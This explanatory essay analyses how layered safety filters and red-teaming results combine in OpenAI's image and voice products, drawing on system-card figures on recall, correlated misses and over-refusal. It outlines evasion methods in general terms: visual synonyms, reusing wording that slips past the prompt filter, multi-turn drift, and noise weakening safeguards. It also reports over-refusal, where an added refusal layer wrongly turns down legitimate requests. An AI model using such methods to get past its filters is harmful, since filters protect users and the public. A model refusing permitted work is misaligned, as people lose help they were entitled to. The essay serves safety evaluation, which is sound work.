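A tester who gets a gory picture out of a bare model has learned that the model can make it. A customer will see that picture only if every filter in the product misses it as well. The two conditions multiply:

**share of prompts ending in a harmful output = share for which the model produces one × share of those that every filter misses**

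Testing the bare model measures the model's own safety. Testing the product measures the combined safety of the model and its filters, but can't show how much each contributes. An unsafe model with excellent filters can score the same as a safe model with mediocre ones. Something close to this happened when OpenAI tested an image generator in 2026.

### One product, two modes

ChatGPT Images 2.0 makes a picture straight away in instant mode, while in thinking mode it reasons first and can use tools such as web search. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes two layers of filters. The prompt layer checks the request before generation starts. The image layer, a multimodal model trained to reason about OpenAI's content rules, checks the generator's inputs and then the finished picture.

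OpenAI designed prompts to draw out forbidden pictures in every category it tracks, such as violence and sexual content. An automated grader judged each picture ten times, and OpenAI took the consensus. It then worked out which of the forbidden pictures each layer would have caught. Thinking mode produced so few forbidden pictures on the first run of 3,112 prompts that OpenAI ran the prompts again to measure recall better. Some of the counts below follow from OpenAI's totals by subtraction.

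| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Forbidden pictures | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Both layers caught | 469 | 173 |
| Only the image layer caught | 129 | 184 |
| Only the prompt layer caught | 60 | 49 |
| Both layers missed | 27 | 58 |
| Combined recall | 96.1% | 87.5% |

The formula gives about 0.87% of all pictures for instant mode (685/3,112 × 27/685) and about 0.84% for thinking mode (464/6,944 × 58/464).

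Before filtering, instant mode produced forbidden pictures more than three times as often as thinking mode, but its filters missed only 4% of them, compared with 12.5% for thinking mode. These differences almost cancel in the finished product. Testing the models alone would have made thinking mode look much safer, and testing the filters alone would have reversed the ranking. The close match is probably partly due to chance. With only 27 misses, instant mode's true rate on prompts like these could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 1.3%. Still, a threefold difference between the finished products, like the one between the models, would have been detectable in this test.

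OpenAI argues that the higher rate of forbidden pictures in instant mode doesn't make the finished product weaker. That is right as long as the filters work. If both layers failed, users would see a forbidden picture for 22% of prompts like these in instant mode, compared with about 7% in thinking mode.

### Why the filters caught less in thinking mode

A filter's recall can vary by mode. The prompt layer caught 77% of the forbidden pictures in instant mode but only 48% in thinking mode.

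OpenAI trained the thinking model to turn a forbidden request into an acceptable picture, a technique it calls safe completion. This training may work best on blatant requests, which are also the easiest for a filter to recognise. The forbidden pictures that still reach the filters would then be fewer but harder to catch. Thinking mode may also sometimes add a forbidden detail while expanding an innocent-looking prompt, and the prompt layer would find nothing to catch in the user's words. OpenAI doesn't report which explanation is right, and both may be.

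Either way, the filters' recall fell sharply. If it had stayed at 96.1% in thinking mode, the filters would have missed about 18 of the 464 forbidden pictures, and only 0.26% of all pictures would have been harmful. A developer that combined the new model's results with the filters' old recall would have underestimated the product's rate of harmful pictures by a factor of three. Developers therefore need to retest filters whenever the model behind them changes, even if the filters stay the same.

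### When both layers miss the same picture

In instant mode, the image layer missed 87 of the 685 forbidden pictures (12.7%) and the prompt layer missed 156 (22.8%). If the misses were unrelated, about 20 pictures (12.7% × 22.8% = 2.9%) would get past both layers, for a combined recall of 97.1%. In fact, 27 pictures got past both, about a third more, for a combined recall of 96.1%.

The same calculation for thinking mode predicts a recall of 88.0%, and the actual recall was 87.5%. Chance could easily produce this difference of about two pictures. Even the instant mode result is only borderline statistically significant, so these data suggest that misses are correlated but don't prove it.

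A second filter helps most when it misses different requests from the first. Both filters can miss the same request when the same feature makes it hard for each of them. With an obscure extremist emblem, for example, the prompt filter may not recognize the name and the image filter may not recognize the shape. The visual synonyms that testers used against DALL-E 2 are less of a problem for a product with both filters. "Red liquid" may get past the prompt filter, but the finished picture still looks like blood, so the image filter may catch it.

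OpenAI didn't adapt its prompts to the filters' responses, so its results may understate how often a determined person could get past both layers. Someone who finds wording that gets past the prompt layer can keep it and vary the rest of the prompt until the image layer fails too.

These figures also depend on the grader. If it wrongly approves a picture, that picture counts as a safe output no matter what the filters do. If the grader and the image layer shared a weakness, the filters would look better than they are. The results would not reveal this, but a human tester looking at the pictures might notice it.

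### What the filters hide

If a tester sent 100 of these prompts to instant mode, the bare model would return about 22 forbidden pictures. The finished product would show about one, along with harmless pictures and refusals. The product's result is the best guide to what a customer might see, but a single forbidden picture gives engineers very little to study.

OpenAI could measure each layer separately only because it let the model finish pictures that the product would have refused to start. In ordinary operation, the prompt layer would have stopped 529 of the 685 forbidden pictures before the model generated them. Engineers can find a weakness from each of the 216 pictures that got past at least one layer, but a tester using the finished product would have seen only the 27 that got past both. Only the image layer stopped most of the other 189, so a bad update to that layer could release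 them.

Filters can hide what a model is able to do. To learn whether Images 2.0 could help someone make a dangerous substance, OpenAI asked it for images such as infographics and had a bioweapons expert check them. The expert judged a few accurate enough that they might help a novice. OpenAI then wrote a biological safety policy specifically for images. The image layer applies this policy to all inputs and outputs, and OpenAI tested the layer on 772 pictures.

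OpenAI also publishes results for text models with the filters off. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) includes a set of deliberately hard conversations about sexual content. Without filters, the model avoided forbidden output in 80.6% of them, down from 85.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.3 Instant. ChatGPT has an added safeguard meant to stop graphic erotic material from reaching users. Because the test excluded that safeguard, the lower score is evidence that the model became more permissive, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT users would see more erotica.

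### The cost of another layer

As a developer adds layers of safeguards, fewer harmful outputs get through, but the product wrongly refuses more requests. OpenAI measured both effects when it released GPT-4o's image generation in March 2025, nine months after the four phases of external testing ended.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes another staged process. OpenAI first tested the model internally to find out what it could do and to choose subjects for external testers. Testers from OpenAI's Red Teaming Network and the data company Scale AI then explored those subjects, and OpenAI let them develop jailbreaks. The addendum doesn't specify how many people took part or which interface they used.

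Before GPT-4o can generate an image, the chat model has to call the image tool, and it can refuse to do so. If it makes the call, classifiers can still block the prompt. After the image is generated, further classifiers and a reasoning model can block it too.

OpenAI turned thousands of the testers' conversations into an automated test and ran it in two configurations, one with only the filters and one in which the chat model could also refuse. It did the same with thousands of synthetic conversations and with a set of written prompts meant to reflect real use. An automated grader scored the results:

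| Test set | Safeguards | Avoided unsafe output | Avoided over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers' conversations | Filters only | 95.5% | 94.1% |
| Testers' conversations | Filters and chat model | 97.1% | 85.6% |
| Synthetic conversations | Filters only | 96.9% | 89.9% |
| Synthetic conversations | Filters and chat model | 97.5% | 83.0% |
| Realistic prompts | Filters only | 92.9% | 99.6% |
| Realistic prompts | Filters and chat model | 93.2% | 99.3% |

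On the testers' conversations, letting the chat model refuse cut unsafe output from 4.5% to 2.9% but raised over-refusal from 5.9% to 14.4%. If OpenAI scored every conversation on both measures, the extra layer prevented 16 unsafe outputs per 1,000 conversations and added 85 wrong refusals, or about five wrong refusals for each unsafe output prevented. The ratio was more than eleven to one on the synthetic conversations and about one to one on the realistic prompts.

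The increase in over-refusal probably varies so much because the test sets contain different numbers of borderline requests. OpenAI generally allows violence in art and fiction but tries to prevent graphic photorealistic violence in certain contexts, so a battle scene for a war novel can be borderline. In the testers' 1,266 conversations about violent, abusive or hateful pictures, the chat model's refusals reduced unsafe output from 8.6% to 4.8%, while over-refusal rose from 8.3% to 20.5%. For erotic content, where the rule is simpler, over-refusal rose only from 8.8% to 11.6%.

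Oddly, the prompts meant to reflect real use produced unsafe output most often, about 7% of the time. This can't plausibly be the rate for all image requests, since many people ask for harmless images such as birthday cards or pictures of their dogs. OpenAI drew the prompts from across its safety categories, so the set almost certainly contains far more risky subjects than ordinary use does.

The addendum has no results with all the safeguards off, so it can't show how often the generator alone would have made a forbidden picture, or what share of those pictures the filters caught. The Images 2.0 card has both figures but, unlike the addendum, no score for over-refusal. Readers therefore can't, for either product, weigh the share of forbidden pictures caught against the rate of over-refusal.

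### Faults that only the product has

Some wrong refusals come from rules that exist only in the product. When GPT-4o's image generation launched, OpenAI didn't let users edit uploaded photorealistic pictures of children. A classifier enforced this by sorting uploads into those with a realistic child, a realistic adult or no realistic person. In a test on nearly 4,000 images, it recognised 97% of the children but only 78% of the adults, and OpenAI had tuned it to label doubtful cases as children. The app may therefore refuse to edit a photo of a young-looking adult, and testers with access only to the bare model would not see that refusal.

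The filters can also depend on the user. OpenAI adds restrictions for people it believes are under 18, so a tester with an ordinary adult account would miss any fault in those restrictions.

Safeguards may also differ between the API and ChatGPT. In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer complained that the API rejected image requests that ChatGPT always accepted, even with the API's moderation set to "low". One complaint is weak evidence of a general difference, but the error message in it would be useful to any tester. It listed the category as sexual content and the stage as "output", so the developer could tell that a filter had blocked a finished picture.

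### Images 2.5 and 2.6

OpenAI tested the next version, Images 2.5, on a new set of hostile prompts. It comes with two models, Sunburst and Flare. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), published on 8 September, compares both with Images 2.0:

| | Safe picture | Blocked | Forbidden picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% |
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
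| Images 2.5 Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% |

Scores from different test sets can't be compared, even when the sets look similar. Images 2.0 scored 0.87% in April but 1.64% on the new prompts. The new prompts may be harder, though OpenAI could also have changed the grading or the filters in the meantime. Comparing Sunburst's 1.09% on the new prompts with the April score would suggest that the product had become worse, even though Sunburst did better than Images 2.0 on the same prompts.

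Sunburst showed a third fewer forbidden pictures than Images 2.0, but OpenAI found that the difference was not statistically significant, either overall or in any category. Its test uses only the prompts on which the two products had different outcomes, and there can't be many of these because both products fail on so few prompts.

The results for single categories are even less reliable. For extremism, the share of forbidden pictures shown fell from 2.56% to zero, but the published percentages are consistent with a category of just 39 prompts, in which Images 2.0 let through one picture. For violent and nonviolent wrongdoing, Sunburst's share rose from 2.45% to 2.86%, which would fit one extra picture in 245 prompts.

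The September test also makes the two factors in the formula harder to separate. In April, OpenAI let the model finish its pictures and then checked what each layer would have done. In September, it counted every blocked prompt as a blocked unsafe generation, although the model might have turned some of those prompts into harmless pictures. For instance, the product blocked 89.1% of the sexual-content prompts given to Sunburst. That shows the product is strict, but we can't tell much from it about what Sunburst would have drawn. Across all categories, the filters' recall for Sunburst is at most about 95%, and it is that high only if every block prevented a forbidden picture.

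The filters in Images 2.5 now check an uploaded picture together with the instruction for editing it, because separate checks could miss a harmful combination. For example, a colleague's portrait and a request to add a prison uniform and a booking number are each harmless alone, but together they produce a fake mugshot.

OpenAI also ran its written tests of biology and cybersecurity knowledge on an image generator by telling the models to write their reasoning and answer inside a picture. It graded only the answer. Neither model reached the level that OpenAI classes as high risk, but the company kept the biological filter.

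Images 2.6 followed on 4 November 2026 and added animated GIFs, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Images 2.6 Brings GIF Creation and 50% Faster Generation* (2026). OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate system card for it, covering evaluations and safeguards. OpenAI limits the Images 2.5 percentages to the models and safeguards it tested, so they shouldn't be applied to the new version. Animation also creates a new problem for the filters, because a GIF can be unacceptable as a sequence even if every frame is acceptable.

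### From hostile prompts to ordinary use

OpenAI wrote the Images 2.0 and 2.5 test prompts to provoke failures, so the results don't show how often the models fail in ordinary use. CIOL reported that people were making about 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's products. A 1% failure rate applied to all of them would mean 40 million forbidden images a week, which is almost certainly far too high.

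Neither the Images 2.0 card nor the Images 2.5 card gives the share of real requests that resemble the test prompts, so outsiders can use the cards to compare versions but not to estimate how much harm reaches the public. If the share were one in 10,000, there would be 400,000 such requests a week, and a 1% failure rate would let through about 4,000 forbidden pictures. If it were one in 100, the same failure rate would let through about 400,000.

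For text, OpenAI has tried to estimate ordinary rates directly. Before the limited release of GPT-5.6 in June 2026, it sampled past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this use of their data. It had the flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, write a new final reply to each one, then used a program to label the replies. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) predicts that about 8.6 in every 100,000 turns would break the harassment policy. This figure estimates only the first factor, because it covers what the model writes before any filter acts. OpenAI left multimodal conversations out of the sample, so there is no such estimate for requests with pictures or speech.

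## Which failures appear under which conditions

OpenAI describes about a dozen faults in GPT-4o's voice features but links only one of them to a testing phase, through a labelled audio clip. This table therefore groups the faults by the least realistic setting that could reveal them, inferred from how each fault works. The testers may have noticed some of them in a more realistic setting.

| Fault | Least realistic setting that could reveal it | Fix | Evidence |
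|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying a stranger by voice | One spoken exchange | Training to refuse | Measured: correct refusals rose from 83% to 98% |
| Refusing to name the source of a famous quotation | One spoken exchange | Training to answer | Measured: correct answers rose from 70% to 83% |
| Unfounded or overconfident claims about a speaker | One spoken exchange | Training to refuse or hedge | Measured: proper responses rose from 60% to 84% |
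| Forbidden content spoken aloud | One spoken exchange | Training carried over from text, and a filter on transcripts | Measured, but with no early score |
| Copyrighted words or music | One spoken exchange | Training, filters, and no singing in the alpha | No score |
| Non-native accent in languages other than English | One spoken exchange | None reported | Testers' observations |
| False claims spoken with emotion | Longer exchange | Still in development | Testers' observations |
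| Imitating the user's voice | Longer exchange | Training on preset voices, and a filter on the outgoing voice | Filter measured; the fault itself described only as rare |
| Weaker safeguards with noise, echo or poor sound | Live use, or a simulation of it | Still in development | Anecdotal |
| Weaker safeguards after interruptions | Live use, or a simulation of it | Still in development | Anecdotal |
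| Signs of attachment | Repeated use | Further study | A few remarks by users |
| Needless disconnections | Voice filter switched on | Still in development | Measured: filter precision of 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages |

OpenAI calls its evidence on the effects of noise, echo and poor sound "anecdotal", and says it saw similar effects with interruptions. It gives no counts, so these findings are decent evidence that the faults exist but don't show how common they are. The measured results are firmer, though they cover fixed sets of questions, often in synthetic speech.

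### One spoken exchange

Because GPT-4o receives the sound itself, a tester can check for speaker identification by playing one recording and asking who is talking. OpenAI worried about surveillance and risks to private individuals, and trained the model to refuse such requests. The model may still answer if the speaker's words identify them, for example when a caller gives their name.

The score for correct refusals measures how willing the model was to name someone, and OpenAI doesn't report how often the names were right. A wrong name could also be harmful, for example if somebody used it to accuse a neighbour of making a threatening call. The fix for famous quotations was less complete, since the released version still mishandled about one in six legitimate requests.

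When asked about a speaker's traits, GPT-4o should refuse to guess those that OpenAI says a voice can't reveal, including race, religion, occupation, criminal history and intelligence. If the user asks about an accent, the model should give a hedged answer, such as "they sound like they have a British accent".

OpenAI gave one combined score for questions about traits like intelligence, which the model should refuse, and questions about accents, so we can't tell which kind improved. In a hypothetical test with 50 questions of each kind, a model could score 84% by refusing 49 of the trait questions and handling 35 of the accent questions properly. A model that refused 35 trait questions and handled 49 accent questions properly would get the same score, but it would be much more worrying because it guessed at traits like intelligence 15 times.

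Outside researchers found a similar division. *A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested the audio version of GPT-4o that OpenAI offered through its API in October 2024. The benchmarks included one with 180 tasks on speech, music and other sounds. The model refused nearly every request to classify a speaker by age or gender, but it answered questions about accents and did better on them than most of the other audio models tested.

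GPT-4o did not refuse consistently, however. In two essentially identical tasks, it had to judge whether two recordings came from the same speaker, and it tended to refuse one task and answer the other. Lin and colleagues suspect that the wording of the instructions or the quality of the recordings made the difference. A red teamer who tried only one of the tasks could have reported that the safeguard worked or that it was missing, depending on the task.

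GPT-4o also refused some harmless requests, such as counting the speakers in a recording or naming the key of a piece of music. It may have been over-refusing, or it may have been unable to do these tasks reliably and had been trained not to guess. An outsider can't easily tell which, and even counting refusals is difficult. Lin and colleagues searched the answers for words such as "sorry" and also had a second language model judge them. A manual check showed that the second model had misjudged many ordinary answers to speech recognition tasks as refusals.

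The product's filter for erotic and violent speech checks transcripts, and OpenAI notes that it wasn't designed for sounds without words, such as moans, screams and gunshots. If the transcript of a scream is blank, the filter has little text to check. OpenAI has some evidence that GPT-4o refuses to make sound effects in general, which would make such sounds less likely, but gives no figures. A tester could check this with a single request, but would need to listen to the reply instead of reading it.

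Some faults can appear in a single exchange but are hard to notice without the right knowledge. Red teamers noticed that GPT-4o sometimes spoke languages other than English with a non-native accent. A tester who doesn't know Polish is unlikely to notice that the model's Polish sounds foreign, however realistic the app is. OpenAI doesn't report a fix or a score for this problem.

OpenAI tested how well GPT-4o handles users' accents by generating spoken questions in 27 English-speaking voices from a wide range of countries and comparing the results with those for three of its own preset voices. The model did slightly but not significantly worse with the 27 voices on tests of knowledge and common sense, and its safety behaviour stayed about the same. Ahmad and colleagues say the variety of voices in the red-teaming data helped OpenAI create these tests.

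### Longer exchanges

In a conversation, the model bases each reply partly on its earlier ones, so a user can start with something harmless, get a small concession and build on it. This gradual drift can't appear in a single exchange, and OpenAI published no score for it in GPT-4o.

For GPT-Live, which replaced GPT-4o's voice mode in 2026, OpenAI built one safety test from real users' recordings and another from artificial prompts. The recordings often had longer conversation histories and repeated attempts to push the model towards unsafe answers. OpenAI found that failures on the recordings could be subtler and less severe than those on the artificial prompts, but still considered them important. A tester working from a list of blatant requests would probably miss many of them.

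It is less clear how many turns it takes to elicit false claims. One prompt may be enough to get a model to read out a false sentence. The GPT-4o testers were more concerned that the model could produce a conspiracy theory and then speak it with emotion. That is easier to achieve over several turns, but OpenAI doesn't report how many the testers needed.

In OpenAI's persuasion study, GPT-4o was less persuasive than people in both audio clips and conversations. Conversations with GPT-4o shifted political opinions by 5.7% on OpenAI's scale, compared with 8.9% for conversations with a person. People were more persuasive in conversations than in clips, but GPT-4o was not. A week later, the effect of the GPT-4o conversations had shrunk to 0.8%.

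These results are reassuring about ordinary political persuasion, but they don't resolve the testers' concern. The study was about party preferences, and OpenAI doesn't report comparing an emotional delivery with a flat one.

### When the model copies the user

In a clip OpenAI published from the testing, GPT-4o suddenly exclaims "No!" and then continues its sentence in a voice similar to the red teamer's.

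OpenAI linked some instances of this imitation to short, often inaudible messages from the user. These may be coughs or road noise picked up while someone drives with the phone in hands-free mode. Spoken conversations also have more turns than typed ones, and more of those turns are cut off or garbled.

OpenAI doesn't explain why such messages would cause the fault. One plausible explanation is that GPT-4o continues a sequence of sounds that contains two voices. After a cough, it may be unclear whose turn comes next, so the model continues the user's side of the conversation. If so, a single exchange could trigger the fault, but a longer one is still a much better place to look for it because it contains more broken turns and more of the user's voice to copy.

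The fault raises two concerns. A model that can copy a voice from a short sample could help a fraudster. The driver in the example, who hasn't asked for a copy, only gets an unsettling reply. OpenAI used the same fixes for both, training the model on preset voices and filtering its outgoing voice.

The filter's recall of 1.0 means it caught every wrong voice in OpenAI's test, which included clips in which the model had copied a voice from the prompt, other preset voices, and various human recordings. A perfect score doesn't rule out misses in real use. For example, if the test had 300 wrong voices, a filter that misses one in 100 would have about a 5% chance of catching them all. OpenAI doesn't give the real number. It also counts only "meaningful" deviations from the preset voice, so the score depends on what it considers meaningful.

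Recall also doesn't measure whether the training worked. The card has no figures for how often GPT-4o-early or the released version slipped into another voice, and OpenAI still described the fault as a weakness of the model. The low remaining risk therefore depends heavily on the filter. Two years later, red teamers tested GPT-Live without system-level safeguards, and OpenAI reported that the model followed its rules on voice cloning by default. This suggests that the newer model depends less on a filter, though OpenAI gives no figures for the newer model either.

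### Noise and interruptions

An engineer can add noise and echo to a recording, so testing them doesn't strictly require a live call. Interruptions are harder to fake with a recording because their timing depends on what the model is saying.

OpenAI doesn't explain why noise or interruptions would weaken GPT-4o's safeguards. Noise might obscure the word that makes a request recognisable as harmful. An interruption might cut off a refusal halfway, so that the model's next reply follows an unfinished refusal. Both are guesses, and testing them would require making the same harmful requests with and without each disturbance.

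Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Voice*, ran this kind of experiment, but on customer service instead of safety. They built a simulated caller who talks to a voice agent, a program that can look up orders and change them. The caller can talk over the agent, cough, or say "hold on" to somebody else in the room. The researchers then added each difficulty separately. This table gives the share of 114 retail tasks, such as returns and exchanges, that each company's agent completed:

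| Condition | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean audio, American accents, no interruptions | 45% | 71% | 48% |
| With noise | 40% | 67% | 46% |
| With varied accents | 44% | 60% | 30% |
| With interruptions, coughs and side remarks | 33% | 57% | 52% |
| With all of these | 30% | 45% | 39% |

Noise had the smallest average effect, about four percentage points. That is roughly five of the 114 tasks, so chance could explain much of it, as well as xAI's apparent improvement when callers interrupted. The larger effects differed by company. Varied accents lowered the score of xAI's agent by 18 points but barely affected Google's, while interruptions and similar disturbances were the most harmful condition for both Google's and OpenAI's agents. A developer therefore can't assume that its model will fail under the same conditions as another company's.

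OpenAI's agent scored 11 points lower with varied accents, whereas OpenAI found that accents made little difference to GPT-4o. The two tests used different models and tasks. OpenAI asked GPT-4o knowledge and common-sense questions, where the model can often work out a misheard word from the rest of the sentence. The retail callers had to give names and email addresses, and one wrong letter can stop the agent from finding the account. Ray and colleagues found that agents often failed at this step even when the caller spelled everything out. However, they used synthetic voices and caution that their accent results are only indicative.

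OpenAI's agent also reacted to sounds that needed no response, ignoring only 6% of coughs, side remarks and murmurs of "mm-hmm". This was a later model than GPT-4o, but the weakness is relevant to the voice imitation because an agent that treats a cough as a message creates the kind of broken turn that OpenAI linked to the imitation.

The agents in the experiment date from December 2025 to February 2026, and *DuplexWorld* (2026), a benchmark published in August, describes current ones as far more capable, so the percentages are already out of date. The method of adding one difficulty at a time is still useful. If someone applied it to harmful requests, it could replace OpenAI's anecdotes about GPT-4o with measurements. Task completion rates are a poor substitute for such a test, because an agent that mishears an email address may still refuse to help with a crime.

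### Signs of attachment

During early testing of GPT-4o, which included red teaming and trials by OpenAI's own staff, OpenAI saw users talk to the model as if they were attached to it. One told it, "This is our last day together." Testers therefore didn't need the finished app to find this kind of language. But the remark implies that the person had used the model before and expected to miss it, and someone who opens a new conversation for each attack is unlikely to develop that feeling.

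Signs of emotional dependence on the model can appear in what the user says even when the model's replies are faultless, so an automated grader that checks only the replies would miss them. OpenAI considered the examples harmless but called for longer studies with more varied users, because a few remarks can't show whether anyone became dependent over months of use.

### Faults that the filter adds

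Conversations can be cut off because a filter misjudged the model's voice only when the model is tested with that filter on. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o, with its voice filter on, disconnected more conversations than necessary when people spoke languages other than English.

OpenAI found the differences between languages by running the filter on data from the red teaming. Finding this fault therefore required the filter and recordings in enough languages, which an internal tool can supply without the app. Using the app would show how the fault affects a customer, who may not know why the call ended.

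The filter's published precision of 0.95 for other languages covers a sample of roughly the 20 most widely spoken, and OpenAI warns that it won't perform equally well in all of them. It could be nearly perfect in most and bad in two or three. The testers spoke 45 languages between them, so the figure probably excludes many of those.

The figure also does not give the share of ordinary calls that the filter would wrongly end. As in the earlier example of 100,000 calls, precision falls when the fault is rare. Suppose the model switched to the wrong voice in 20 of 20,000 calls and the filter caught all 20. To keep its precision at 0.95, the filter could wrongly end at most one of the other 19,980 calls.

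OpenAI doesn't publish the share of good conversations that the filter stops, which is the useful number for a user. The difference between 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages may be larger than it looks. If each test had as many good conversations as bad ones, the filter wrongly stopped about 4.2% of the good ones in English and 5.3% in other languages, or about a quarter more.

Longer calls also give the filter more chances to make a mistake, because it checks the audio continuously. If it wrongly stopped 5% of two-minute test conversations, and each further two minutes carried the same independent risk, it would stop about 40% of 20-minute calls. The real increase would probably be smaller, because a voice that the filter handles well at the start is likely to cause few problems later. Even so, a test made up of short conversations could badly underestimate how often the filter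 interrupts long ones.

OpenAI's protection against copyright violations had a similar drawback, because the ban on singing during the alpha also ruled out folk songs that nobody owns. OpenAI said it would track how well these measures worked, but the system card has no score for how much copyrighted material they stopped or how many harmless requests they blocked.

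## Turning testers' findings into repeatable tests

A tester's report describes a fault found in one conversation with one version of a model. To learn how common the fault is and whether the next version still has it, a developer needs a test that a program can run repeatedly. Ahmad and colleagues consider such tests critical to getting full value from external red teaming, which takes too much time and money to repeat whenever a model changes.

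### From one picture to a thousand prompts

DALL-E 3, OpenAI's 2023 image generator, is an example of this. A language model wrote the prompts for DALL-E 3, so there was text to check before any image existed. According to Ahmad and colleagues, testers with open-ended instructions found gaps involving images that could spread false information, jailbreaks that led to sexually explicit images, and images of self-harm.

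Suppose one of these testers gets the model to produce a realistic photograph of a flooded polling station in a town that had not flooded. The tester saves the prompt and the picture, files them under misinformation and rates the risk. The rating depends on timing and other circumstances, since the picture could do much more damage just before an election than a year later. Two testers may also mean different things by "medium", so their written reasons matter. OpenAI built automatic tests for only some of the areas where testers had found gaps, so the ratings presumably help the company choose which findings to pursue.

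Staff then decide whether the picture broke a rule, using an existing policy if one covers it. If none does, the company can write a new policy or change what it wants the model to do. A picture of the flooded polling station might be fine as a still from a film, so a useful rule has to specify what makes it deceptive, such as a real town's name or a fake news caption. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that testers and the company may disagree about what is acceptable. The test uses the company's view, so a finding that the company considers harmless will never lower a score.

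Some rules are easy to turn into a test. When GPT-4o imitated its users' voices, OpenAI decided that the model should always speak in the chosen preset voice, and a program can check that. A good reply to someone in distress is much harder to define. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts to improve how ChatGPT recognises and responds to distress.

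Once the rule is settled, developers can use the tester's prompt to generate many others. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 write new prompts based on the testers' own. Given the prompt for a flooded polling station, it might write prompts for a burning courthouse or a collapsed bridge, or describe the same flood indirectly. These variants help catch fixes that are too narrow, such as a filter that blocks only the words "polling station" and so stops the original prompt but not the one for the courthouse.

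A thousand variants contain less information than a thousand separate findings because variants of one seed tend to succeed or fail together. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent prompts by dividing the total by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per seed and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 20 seeds, 50 variants of each and a correlation of 0.2, the 1,000 prompts provide about as much information as 93 independent ones (1,000 ÷ 10.8). A developer who treated all 1,000 as independent would be far too confident in the score.

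The next step is grading. OpenAI used a GPT-4 classifier to check that the language model either refused a forbidden request or rewrote it sufficiently before passing it to DALL-E 3. This saves time and computation because nobody has to generate or look at a picture, but it would miss a picture that turned out worse than its prompt. That is a reason to grade finished pictures too, as OpenAI later did with Images 2.0.

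Automatic graders can be quite reliable when the questions are narrow. Scale AI's *Audio MultiChallenge*, a test of spoken conversation, breaks each task into yes-or-no questions about the model's final answer and uses a language model to answer them. The grader's agreement with people was about 0.87 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The questions cover things like whether the model remembered an earlier instruction, so the result doesn't show that a program could judge emotional dependence equally well.

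Grading errors also matter more as models improve. If a model gives 30 bad answers in 1,000 and the grader misjudges 3% of both good and bad answers, the grader will flag about 29 of the bad answers and about 29 of the 970 good ones. The model will appear to fail nearly twice as often as it does, and about half of the recorded failures will be the grader's mistakes.

OpenAI can then run the same prompts on every new version to see whether an old fault has returned. The score will gradually become less informative if developers also train the model on these prompts or similar ones, because a high score may then mean only that the model has learned to handle those particular kinds of requests.

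Some findings raise a question that needs its own experiment rather than a list of similar prompts. Red teamers discovered that GPT-4 could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64, which represents data as a string of ordinary characters. OpenAI then designed an experiment to test whether the model could encrypt or compress a passage so that another model could recover it.

### Reading the old tests aloud

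OpenAI reused its large collection of written tests to test GPT-4o's speech. OpenAI's speech generator, Voice Engine, read the prompts aloud, and GPT-4o answered in speech. A program graded a transcript of each answer by the same rules as written replies. OpenAI left out or rewrote material that people would be unlikely to say to a voice assistant, such as equations, code and text that depends on its layout.

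The scores for speech and text were close:

| | Text | Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Avoided unsafe answers | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Avoided over-refusal | 0.81 | 0.82 |

Most of the model's refusal training carried over to speech, but the rate of unsafe answers rose from 5% in text to 7% in speech. OpenAI doesn't report how many prompts it used. With fewer than about 1,100 in each format, the difference would not be statistically significant.

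In the over-refusal tests, the model refused nearly one in five acceptable requests in both formats. It would refuse ordinary requests, such as those for recipes, far less often, because over-refusal tests normally use harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones.

The conversion loses information twice, first when the speech generator reads the question aloud and again when a transcript replaces the spoken answer. Suppose a user says "I'm fine, don't worry about me" slowly and in a flat voice. If the generator reads the line brightly, a cheerful reply would suit the test recording but be badly wrong for the real user. Clean recordings also leave out noise and cross-talk, so they can't show how the model responds if someone else in the room gives it an instruction the user didn't intend. OpenAI tested accents separately.

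Transcripts don't capture tone of voice, so a sincere apology and a mocking one can have the same transcript. OpenAI lists stray background noise, sound effects and unexpected voices among the faults a transcript can miss.

Developers can make the test questions realistic again by using recordings of people, and OpenAI sometimes reused red teamers' conversations to check its safeguards against a variety of voices. To catch faults in how the answers sound, developers need a grader that processes audio. The voice classifier does this, but it detects only departures from the preset voice. It would miss a mocking apology in that voice, and someone would have to notice that fault before anyone thought to build a classifier for it.

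### Real recordings and invented ones

By the time GPT-Live replaced Advanced Voice Mode in July 2026, OpenAI had nearly two years of public use to draw on. It built two new safety tests for the launch. For the first, it used recordings from users who had agreed to share their voice conversations, after checking their permissions and taking steps to remove personal information. For the second, it generated prompts from its safety policies and converted them to speech, which let it include situations that are rare in real recordings.

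OpenAI compared Advanced Voice Mode with GPT-Live-1, the models for paying users, and compared the smaller mini versions of each, which are for free users. In each pair of numbers in this table, the first is the Advanced Voice Mode score and the second is the GPT-Live score. Higher scores are safer.

| Category | Real audio, main models | Synthetic audio, main models | Real audio, mini models | Synthetic audio, mini models |
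|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.96 → 0.97 | 0.76 → 0.97 | 0.97 → 0.95 | 0.85 → 0.95 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 → 0.97 | 0.63 → 0.97 | 0.60 → 0.94 | 0.63 → 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 → 0.90 | 0.57 → 0.84 | 0.78 → 0.84 | 0.47 → 0.81 |
| Personal data | 0.96 → 0.96 | 0.90 → 0.97 | 0.95 → 0.95 | 0.79 → 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 → 0.82 | 0.72 → 0.91 | 0.78 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.89 |
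| Self-harm | 0.89 → 0.96 | 0.72 → 0.98 | 0.81 → 0.92 | 0.71 → 0.96 |
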